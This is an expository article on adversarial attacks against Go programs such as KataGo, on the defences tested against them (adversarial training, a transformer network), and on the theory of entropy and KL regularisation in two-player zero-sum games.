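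Dewey and colleagues state that their scores are lower bounds. An attacker with hidden layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size was not limiting the attack. A different learning algorithm might still do better, as might an attacker that could query Solly's policy during the game, as ISMCTS-BR does. The results also do not show how much of Solly's resistance comes from regularisation, since that would require a second agent, trained the same way without the regularisation term and attacked with the same effort.

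## Defence trials in Go

After the ring attack became public, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program to resist it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested Wu's version and two defences of their own. They played the old attacker against the defended programs and also trained new attackers against each one.

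Go programs should be easy to defend. They already play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The rules create no inherent trade-off between ordinary strength and safety against a worst-case opponent. A novice can also learn to guard against the known weakness.

### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness because an attacker's win rate does not show whether the victim's error was obvious, how hard it was to find, or whether more search would have corrected it.

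A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. The precise definition uses an imaginary, all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because a person choosing them would have to foresee the program's errors or outplay it everywhere. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as some beginners' habit of wasting moves to capture stones that could never escape, which happens to stop an attacker from using those stones later.

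Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a policy $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search,

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T}\{C(T):\ \text{the attacker from } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\}$$

where $T$ is a method of training an attacker and $C(T)$ is the compute it uses. The attacker may not use more compute per move than the victim. Researchers can express the result as a fraction of the compute that went into the victim. At $p=0.5$ the fraction cannot exceed 1, because anyone who repeated the victim's own training would get a player that wins half of its games against it.

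Exploitability takes no account of this cost. A successful attacker bounds both quantities, exploitability from below and training-compute robustness from above.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results against an attacker improve as the victim searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues play the victim against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs to add much more search to beat the attacker than to beat its copy, extra search is a poor remedy for the weakness the attacker exploits.

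### How they trained the new attackers

The attackers learned by victim-play, as in the original study, and used 600 visits per move in the tests. Most started as copies of the fully trained ring attacker or a descendant of it. To look for different strategies, Tseng and colleagues started others from a version saved early in the original run, before it had learned to capture rings. Each attacker first trained against an easier version of its victim, either one that searched little or one saved partway through the defence training, and then against stronger versions as its win rate rose. Few of these training runs gave the victim more than about 1,000 visits per move, but the tests gave it up to 65,536.

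### Training from ring positions

KataGo's own defence, which the study calls positional adversarial training, is to start some self-play games from positions modelled on the ring attack. When this began in December 2022, the positions were hand-written and used in 0.08% of games. KataGo plays both sides, so its network learns from games in which one side captures the ring or the other saves it. Wu later added ring positions found by online players, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

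The new training reduced the old attacker's win rate to 0%. But Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned that attacker against KataGo's May 2023 network, and the fine-tuned version won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had received about three times as much of the new training as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker over several months, repeatedly switching it to the latest KataGo network. Against the December network, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

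In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker to KataGo's training. The attacker then won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues next fine-tuned the attacker from May 2023 for 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). The new attacker built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save compute.

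The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 92%, for a fine-tuned attacker that used 8% of the compute spent on the defence, but it does not give the number of visits. The 8% fits the attacker with the larger rings, because fine-tuning had taken 1,448 GPU-days in total since the original attacker, and KataGo had trained for about 18,400 GPU-days since the ring positions were added to its training. If the figure is for that attacker, the 92% must come from games with fewer than 4,096 visits.

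The defence narrowed the attack. The attacker that won 65% of its games against the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker had varied it. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended program by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack at 512 visits. He succeeded only after disguising the decisive threat to the ring as an ordinary move to capture something else. The larger ring was easier for him, and he beat the December network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

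### The gift attack

One attacker that started from the early version found a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. Training the attacker took 6% of the compute used to train that network.

The attack relies on groups that look dead. A group of stones is safe once it has two "eyes", empty points inside it that the opponent cannot fill. The attacker leaves groups that seem certain to end up with fewer than two. The trick then runs as follows:

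1. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, which lets the attacker capture both.
2. The attacker takes the two stones. KataGo would normally recapture one stone at once.
3. That recapture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which a rule called positional superko forbids. KataGo has to play elsewhere.
4. The attacker uses its next move to secure a second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

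KataGo gains nothing from the gift even under rules without superko. Its network had also trained with superko and receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, began to offer harmless gifts at move 206, and lost because of two harmful ones at moves 344 and 366.

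More search protects KataGo much better from the gift attack than from the ring attacks, and the attacker's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. The damage always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so the search doesn't need to be deep to find it. In a ring attack, the capture can come almost any number of moves after the fatal mistake. Pelrine managed the gift attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo didn't offer the gift.

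The weakness that the gift attacker exploits probably existed before the ring training, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge the gift positions. The attacker had probably specialised in leading one particular network into those positions, which would explain why it won no games against the undefended 2022 network. Without Wu's finding, that result would seem to suggest that the ring training had created the weakness by damaging KataGo's judgement elsewhere.

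After Wu also added gift positions to the training, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift attacker against that network, so this result shows resistance to only one fixed opponent.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand depends on people noticing each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the process in their second defence, iterated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

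1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker levels off.
2. Freeze the victim and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of victim search or the compute budget runs out.

Tseng and colleagues aimed to get 90% of the training data from self-play. In preliminary runs, the network often lost ordinary strength when self-play supplied 80% or less of the data, and it learned to resist the attacker more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. A self-play game yields data from both sides, but a game against the attacker yields data only from the victim's side, so 90% of the data corresponds to about 82% of the games, which leaves 18% for games against the attacker.

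At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. It also beat the earlier attackers, perhaps because its training data still included games against them. It rarely won every game, even though these attackers play badly by normal standards. The victims also became slightly weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim.

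No victim trained against the ninth attacker. It won 59% of games against the final victim when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the attacker had never faced more than 512 visits in training. All nine attackers captured rings of stones, but the rings differed in size and position, and the group inside them differed in shape, from a large block in the second round to a diamond of four stones in the ninth. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but the network had to learn nearly every variation separately.

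In the middle rounds, weak attackers made victims look more robust than they were. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker later beat all of those victims, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

They also trained two attackers outside the nine rounds. One started from the early version that had not yet learned about rings, but still learned to capture them. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's compute. This attacker leads the victim to build a ring containing "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The attacker threatens to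 split a joint, the victim connects it, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones the attacker left exposed.

At 4,096 visits this attacker won 4% of games. The other new attacker started from the finished ring attacker and passes on its first few moves. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

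In the games where the victim used 512 visits, the attackers used 600, but this extra search does not explain their wins. The attacker that exploits bamboo joints still won 13% of games without searching, and the one that passes won 91% with 64 visits.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are some evidence that the defence helped, because the original attacker quickly went from winning at low visits to winning at high ones against the undefended network. But although both new attackers had stopped improving, progress can resume without warning. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth attacker's results also show that the final victim still has weaknesses at high visits, whether or not a fresh attacker can find them with little compute.

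### Why attack cost eighteen times as much as defence

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Much of the difference comes from what each side had to learn. The victim was already an excellent player and had to correct one kind of mistake against a fixed opponent. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. The attacker had to find a new way to win after the victim had learned to counter the old one, and at first it had few wins to learn from.

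The attackers needed 3,587 million training steps and the victims 256 million, a ratio of 14 to 1. Each step took only about 1.3 times as much compute for the attackers. Compute still affected when training stopped, because doubling the victim's search makes each training game take much more of it. For this reason, several attackers never trained against victims using more than 64 visits.

Some of the gap is specific to this experiment. The attackers' total includes 1,005 GPU-days for the ninth attacker, which was used to test the defence rather than to train it. It also includes about 420 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved in the fourth round by starting the attacker's training against a victim that used less search.

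The ratio does not show that the defender has an advantage. The victim learns only from attacks that somebody has found, so anyone who wants a program that resists all attacks has to find them as well as train the victim against them, while an outsider needs to find only one more. Finding attacks was the more demanding step, which limited how many kinds the victim could meet in training, and nine closely related ones were not enough.

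### Replacing the network's architecture

The third defence tested an explanation for the ring weakness. KataGo and the other programs that lose to ring attacks use convolutional networks, though for two closed-source programs this is only probable. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. Wu had suggested that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart they are.

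Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it is just short of the highest rating any human has held. It won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. Self-play had also left early versions of KataGo with this weakness, which people fixed by adding positions from that opening to its training.

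The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the defended programs to defeat with a ring.

This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in much the same way, and the attacker tuned against the transformer beat it too, so the attack does not depend on a peculiarity of transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength. As training raised each network's average strength, the original attacker beat it more often, so its worst-case performance fell.

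The transformer still lost regularly on 13×13 boards. If the problem were that 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring around the board, it should have done much better there, because the rings are shorter. Pelrine and his colleagues also constructed an 11×11 position that Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or a different architecture might still solve the problem.

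The remaining possible causes are AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. Tseng and colleagues favour self-play as the cause. They suggest that a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning has little incentive to explore, and can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. This fits the evidence, including the flying dagger loss, but the transformer experiment did not test it, because the transformer and KataGo both learned by self-play. They also shared input features, output layers and search method. To test the suggestion, researchers would need to vary the training opponents and keep everything else the same.

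The nine-round experiment varied the opponents, but the resulting program still loses to attacks based on rings of stones. This is weak evidence against the value of diversity, because all the attackers descended from one ancestor and pursued the same basic plan.

### Did the defences fail or raise the cost of attack?

The table shows the main results. "Compute" is the attacker's training compute as a percentage of the victim's, and the attacker's figure includes compute inherited from earlier attackers. The last three columns give the attacker's win rate at each level of victim search.

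| Victim | Attacker | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring attacker | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attacker | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger-ring attacker | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
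| Final victim of nine rounds | Bamboo-joint attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned ring attacker | 467% | – | – | 78% |

All three defences failed by the human standard. An amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could stop the ring attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not making the gift. The defended programs also failed the search test against their strongest attackers, because they needed more extra search to overcome those attackers than to overcome a copy of themselves.

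The results on cost are less clear. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary for general readers, the team reports that the new attacks needed more training compute than the attack on undefended KataGo. The totals agree, at 2,223 GPU-days for the original attacker, 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network and 7,337 for the ninth attacker in the iterated defence. But the attacker that beat the May 2024 network inherited most of its 3,671 days from attackers that already existed, and its final stage took only 293. KataGo's own training had also become more expensive, so the attacker's share of the victim's compute barely changed, from 10% to 9%. Only the nine-round defence raised that share substantially. (The 467% for the transformer mostly reflects how briefly the victim had trained. The fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, less than the victim's 563.)

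Attackers' win rates fell, another sign of progress. At 4,096 visits, attackers won 97% of games against undefended KataGo, 75% against the May 2024 network and 59% against the victim after nine rounds. If there are no draws and the players alternate colours, these rates give the attacker average payoffs of 0.94, 0.50 and 0.18. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, which is below break-even and so does not prove that the final victim is exploitable at that setting.

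These payoffs are lower bounds on exploitability, so they cannot show how far it fell. KataGo's network design also changed between 2022 and 2024, and the program went through a great deal of ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues had no version that had received the same training without the ring positions, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes.

The evidence suggests that adversarial training removed each known attack with little compute and made the next one less reliable against deep search, but did not teach the networks to evaluate rings in general. In the published version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a program could train against many more of them, or developing learning methods that might generalise from the few it has seen. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning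 while it is under attack, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

The newest network in these trials dates from May 2024. KataGo's developer began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their software would have needed further work to run them. The results therefore do not show how vulnerable those or later networks are.

The study also did not test entropy regularisation, KL constraints or training against a varied population. Tseng and colleagues mention PSRO, a population method, and DeepNash, a regularised agent for the board game Stratego, only as approaches that might find weaknesses like the ring and remove them through training. The failure of the three defences is not evidence against either approach. In a comparable trial, researchers would train new attackers against both a Go program with the proposed remedy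 and a control, from more than one starting point and at several levels of search.

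## What theory says about entropy and KL terms

The Go trials did not test entropy bonuses or KL constraints, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about both, mostly for games small enough to analyse in full. Their results concern whether two learning players settle on stable policies and, separately, how exploitable those policies are.

### The regularised game

Suppose two players each choose once, at the same time, from $m$ and $n$ actions. A matrix $A$ lists what the row player wins and the column player loses. If both players receive an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$, the row player maximises and the column player minimises

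$$f_\tau(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\pi_1^\top A\,\pi_2+\tau H(\pi_1)-\tau H(\pi_2)$$

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, because the two forms here differ only by the constant $\tau(\log m-\log n)$, which does not affect any player's choices. The KL penalty can also use any other reference policy $\rho$.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start from the known fact that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any $\tau>0$. In it, the players' probabilities satisfy

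$$\pi_1(a)\propto \exp\!\big([A\pi_2]_a/\tau\big),\qquad \pi_2(b)\propto \exp\!\big(-[A^\top\pi_1]_b/\tau\big)$$

This is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model players with a noisy view of their payoffs. Each player takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. An action whose expected payoff is $\tau$ higher than another's is $e\approx 2.7$ times as likely.

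A few lines show how exploitable this equilibrium can be in the original game, without the bonuses. Let $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the equilibrium and $\pi_1'$ any other policy for the row player. Switching to $\pi_1'$ cannot raise the regularised payoff, so

$$\pi_1'^\top A\pi_2+\tau H(\pi_1')\le \pi_1^\top A\pi_2+\tau H(\pi_1)$$

Rearranging gives the most that the switch can gain in real payoff:

$$\pi_1'^\top A\pi_2-\pi_1^\top A\pi_2\le\tau\big(H(\pi_1)-H(\pi_1')\big)\le\tau\log m$$

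The same steps bound the column player's gain by $\tau\log n$. NashConv is the sum of the two gains, so it is at most $\tau(\log m+\log n)$. A designer can therefore make the pair of policies nearly unexploitable by choosing a small enough $\tau$ in advance.

In long games this bound is much less useful, because entropy accumulates over turns. If each side makes 100 moves and chooses among 200 options each time, the bound on NashConv is about $1{,}060\,\tau$. With payoffs between −1 and 1, NashConv cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when $\tau$ is below about 0.002. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, find the same dependence on length in games that discount later payoffs by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The entropy terms can raise the value of a pair of policies by up to $\tau\log m/(1-\gamma)$, where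 $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the effective length of the game in steps.

### A worked example

In one example game, the row player wins 2 if both players choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 if they choose differently. If the row player chooses its first action with probability $p$, its average payoff is $3p-1$ against the column player's first action and $1-2p$ against the second. Both averages equal 0.2 at $p=0.4$, so the value of the game is 0.2. In equilibrium, each player chooses its first action 40% of the time.

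Solving the two logit equations numerically gives the following results. The exploitability figures refer to the original game, without the bonuses.

| Policies | Row plays first action | Column plays first action | Row's exploitability | Column's exploitability | NashConv | Bound on NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | – |
| $\tau=1$ | 48.9% | 39.1% | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
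| $\tau=0.1$ | 40.9% | 39.3% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large bonus leaves the row player almost as exploitable as uniform play. A small bonus leaves a small bias, which at low temperatures shrinks in proportion to $\tau$, with each player's exploitability at about $0.16\,\tau$. Training for longer doesn't remove this bias, because the players are already at the equilibrium of the game with the bonus included. Rock-paper-scissors has no such bias because its Nash equilibrium is uniform.

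The row player's error comes from the column player's entropy bonus. Under the logit rule, the column player plays its two actions in a 40:60 ratio only if the second action's payoff is $0.405\,\tau$ higher than the first's, and the row player has to leave equilibrium to create that difference. If the column player had no bonus, the row player would maximise its worst-case payoff plus its own entropy. At $\tau=1$, moving from 40% to 41% would lower its worst-case payoff by 0.02 and raise its entropy by only 0.004, so it would stay at exactly 40% and be unexploitable.

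*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute equilibria when only one player has an entropy bonus, by solving a convex optimisation problem at each stage. Cen and colleagues' theorem on learning equilibria allows the two players different temperatures, but the convergence speed it guarantees depends on the lower temperature, and the guarantee disappears when one player has no bonus.

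### Why unregularised learning cycles

In the example, the row player gains by raising $p$ whenever the column player's probability $q$ of its first action is above 0.4. The column player gains by lowering $q$ whenever $p$ is above 0.4. If each follows the slope of its own payoff,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=5q-2,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=-(5p-2)$$

Under these equations, the players circle the equilibrium without getting any closer, because each one's improvement changes what the other should do. In practice, learning takes steps of some size $\eta$, and each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends farther from the equilibrium. The squared distance grows by a factor of $1+25\eta^2$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance doubles about every six steps until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

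A pull toward a fixed point, with strength $\alpha$, changes the factor to $(1-\eta\alpha)^2+25\eta^2$. With $\alpha=2$ and the same steps of 0.1, it is 0.89, so the policies spiral inward. They spiral toward a compromise between the Nash equilibrium and the point of attraction, however. (This pull is a quadratic penalty, which makes the arithmetic simple. An entropy bonus has the same effect near its equilibrium.)

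Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that the problem also occurs in sequential games with hidden information. They study follow-the-regularised-leader, in which each player favours the actions with the highest total past payoffs and a regulariser keeps its choices smooth. When the equilibrium gives every action some probability, learning preserves volume (a cloud of starting points never shrinks) and its paths stay within bounds. By a theorem of Poincaré's, almost every path must then return close to its starting point again and again, which rules out convergence.

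The regulariser inside this learning rule does not prevent the cycling, because it smooths each player's response to past payoffs but leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. An agent can therefore act randomly throughout training and still never settle. Averaging all past policies does give an equilibrium, but averaging neural networks is hard, so researchers want the latest policy itself to converge.

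This theory is less relevant to Go than to poker. Go has no hidden information, so its equilibrium doesn't require randomness, and the recurrence theorem does not apply.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

To stop the cycling, Perolat and colleagues change the payoffs. In a game with one simultaneous choice, player $i$ receives

$$r_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\tau\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

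The player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same. The game is still zero-sum, and in expectation the two added reward terms are the KL penalties from the regularised game.

The convergence proof uses the KL divergence of the current policies from the regularised equilibrium. Under continuous learning with an entropy regulariser, this divergence falls at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$ in the one-shot game. In a sequential game with this reward, the guaranteed rate also depends on how often the opponent's play reaches each situation, so rarely reached situations can slow convergence. A higher $\tau$ speeds up learning but moves the result further from the original game's equilibrium.

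Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method that grew out of this work, removes the bias by moving the reference:

1. Start with the uniform policy as the reference.
2. Let both players learn in the game with the changed payoffs until they settle on its equilibrium.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference, and go back to step 2.

If $\pi_k$ is the policy pair after round $k$ and $\pi^*$ a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then

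$$D(\pi^*\|\pi_k)\le D(\pi^*\|\pi_{k-1})-D(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1})$$

where each $D$ is the sum over both players. Each round brings the policies closer to equilibrium unless they have stopped moving. If they have, policy and reference are the same, the KL penalty no longer pulls in any direction, and the players are at an equilibrium of the original game.

In the worked example with $\tau$ fixed at 1, NashConv is about 0.20, 0.16, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 after each of the first five rounds. The row player's own exploitability falls less steadily, from 0.177 to 0.063 and 0.030, then rises to 0.064 before falling again. The policies spiral inward, so a single player can become temporarily more exploitable while NashConv falls.

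Perolat and colleagues prove convergence to an exact equilibrium only when every Nash equilibrium gives each action some probability, though they conjecture that convergence holds more generally. The restriction matters because many real games have actions no good player would ever take. The proof also assumes that step 2 finishes. With neural networks, they instead change the reference after a fixed number of steps and blend the old and new payoffs during the first half of each period, so that the game doesn't change abruptly.

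### Magnetic mirror descent

Another way to get convergence is to put the reference into the update itself. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call their algorithm magnetic mirror descent and the reference policy the magnet. At each step, both players:

1. Estimate the payoff $q_t(a)$ of every action against the opponent's current policy.
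2. Choose the new policy that maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)q_t(a)-\alpha D(\pi\|\rho)-\frac1\eta D(\pi\|\pi_t)$$

3. Repeat from the new pair of policies.

The weight $\alpha$ plays the role of the temperature and decides where learning ends. The last term, which measures the distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, only limits the size of each step. With a finite set of actions, step 2 has an exact solution:

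$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}$$

Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the regularised equilibrium if $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. The KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of $1+\eta\alpha$ per step. When $\alpha$ is 0, there is no such guarantee, and a version of the method that uses Euclidean distance is known to cycle or diverge.

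A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias but slows learning. In the worked example, where $L$ is 2, the largest permitted step with $\alpha=1$ is 0.25, and the divergence halves in about three steps. With $\alpha=0.1$ the largest step is 0.025, and halving takes up to 278 steps. In Cen and colleagues' method, each player predicts the opponent's next policy before updating. This allows larger steps, so halving the divergence with $\alpha=0.1$ takes about 28 steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual learning may be faster.

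In games with several turns, the theorem for magnetic mirror descent requires both players to regularise whole sequences of their own actions. Programs based on neural networks usually regularise each decision separately. Sokota and colleagues found that this simpler version also converged in their tests, but they did not prove that it always does.

With a fixed magnet, magnetic mirror descent converges to a quantal response equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses this algorithm and R-NaD to train agents for games with hidden information, therefore describes the algorithm's exploitability as bounded away from zero. Rock-paper-scissors with a uniform magnet is an exception. To reach a Nash equilibrium, the designer has to lower $\alpha$ over time or move the magnet. Sokota and colleagues show only by experiment that these variants work.

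Papers disagree about what has been proved since then. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, write that KL-regularised algorithms of this kind eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium if the magnet slowly follows the policy or the weight falls. *NashDreamer*, published a month later, reports no known convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with either change. For related methods, Perolat and colleagues proved convergence with a moving reference under the conditions described above. Zeng and colleagues proved it with a falling entropy weight, using ordinary gradient steps and a separate table entry for every state and action. Their error after $k$ steps is on the order of $k^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many steps.

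### What staying near a reference guarantees

All of these algorithms aim at an equilibrium. A designer may instead want to improve a policy that is already good without making it more exploitable, and a KL limit can help with that. Let $D$ be the divergence between the distributions of complete games that policy $\pi$ and reference $\rho$ produce against the same opponent. The opponent's moves follow the same rule in both cases, so only the player's own choices contribute:

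$$D=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Pinsker's inequality states that two distributions with divergence $D$ differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability they give to any event. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their averages then differ by at most twice that amount:

$$|u(\pi,b)-u(\rho,b)|\le 2\sqrt{D/2}=\sqrt{2D}$$

for an opponent $b$. If $D$ is at most 0.02 against every opponent, no opponent's result can change by more than $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. This includes the best response to each policy, so the exploitability of $\pi$ is within 0.2 of the reference's.

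The bound limits how much better a policy can do than its reference, as well as how much worse, so staying close to a bad reference preserves its faults. The ring attacker won an average of 0.95 a game from KataGo at 4,096 visits. Any policy that stays within a divergence of 0.02 of that player in games against the attacker must still lose at least 0.75 a game to it. Breaking even would take a divergence of at least 0.45, and often much more. If the reference gives a saving move a probability of 1%, always playing that move adds $\log 100\approx4.6$ to $D$ by itself.

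The limit also has to apply to the total divergence over the whole game. A divergence of 0.02 on each of 100 moves adds up to 2, which makes the bound 2, too loose to be informative. The divergence also has to be measured on the positions an attacker would produce. Training normally averages the KL penalty over self-play games, where rings rarely occur, so a policy with a small average divergence can still depart from its reference in the positions an attacker would seek out.

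Kubicek and colleagues prove a related result that does not need the divergence as an assumption. They study a program that continues to train during a game, starting from a finished policy called the blueprint, which also serves as a fixed magnet. Let $\varepsilon$ be the blueprint's NashConv and $\eta$ now the weight of the KL penalty. When the program solves the whole regularised game,

$$D(\pi_1\|\rho_1)+D(\pi_2\|\rho_2)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta},\qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi)\le\varepsilon+\|R\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

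where $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute payoff. The first inequality holds because moving away from the blueprint costs $\eta$ per unit of divergence, while the players have only $\varepsilon$ in total to gain by it. The second then follows from Pinsker's inequality.

A perfect blueprint therefore stays unchanged, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the blueprint gets worse. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a blueprint NashConv of 0.02 and the weight of 0.2 used in the experiments, the upper bound on the new NashConv is 0.65. If the blueprint's NashConv is 1, the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible NashConv.

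The bound, which limits the harm a policy can do by leaving a good reference, also loosens as the weight falls. The bound for the quantal response equilibrium, which limits the bias a policy keeps by staying close to the uniform policy, tightens instead. No single weight makes both bounds small unless the reference is already good.

The theorem's guarantee does not extend to a program that solves only the rest of the game from its current position. Kubicek and colleagues give an example based on matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose heads two-thirds of the time. If the first player assumes that the opponent has followed this policy, heads and tails earn the same on average, so always choosing heads looks as good as any other choice. An opponent who switches to tails then holds the first player to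 0, below the game's value of 2/3. A fixed magnet discourages drift towards such a policy. A magnet that follows the policy, as in R-NaD, removes bias in training, but during play it lets the drift continue until the policy is a best response to the assumed opponent.

### Monte Carlo tree search already contains a KL term

KataGo's AlphaZero-style search also regularises. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed that the visit counts in this kind of search approximately solve a KL-regularised problem whose reference policy comes from the program's own network.

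The selection rule described earlier picks the move with the highest value of $Q_a+cP_a\sqrt N/(1+N_a)$, where $P_a$ is the network's probability and $N_a$ the number of visits. Visiting a move lowers its exploration term, so over many simulations the rule keeps the scores of the visited moves roughly level. Call the common level $\kappa$. Solving for the share of visits $y_a=N_a/N$ gives approximately

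$$y_a=\frac{\lambda P_a}{\kappa-Q_a},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c}{\sqrt N}$$

These are also the proportions that maximise

$$\sum_a y_aQ_a-\lambda D(P\|y)$$

as setting the derivative equal to a common constant confirms. The search therefore balances its estimated values against closeness to the network. The KL term has its arguments in the opposite order from those above, so it mainly penalises the search for neglecting moves that the network likes. The calculation treats the values $Q_a$ as fixed, although they change as the tree grows.

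A KL constraint toward the move probabilities of KataGo's own network would therefore not be a new kind of constraint, since every AlphaZero-style program already has one. The constraint also weakens with more search. If $c$ is 1, $\lambda$ falls from about 0.016 at 4,096 visits to about 0.0003 at 10 million. KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the ring attacker at 10 million visits, so an overly strong constraint cannot be the main reason for those losses.

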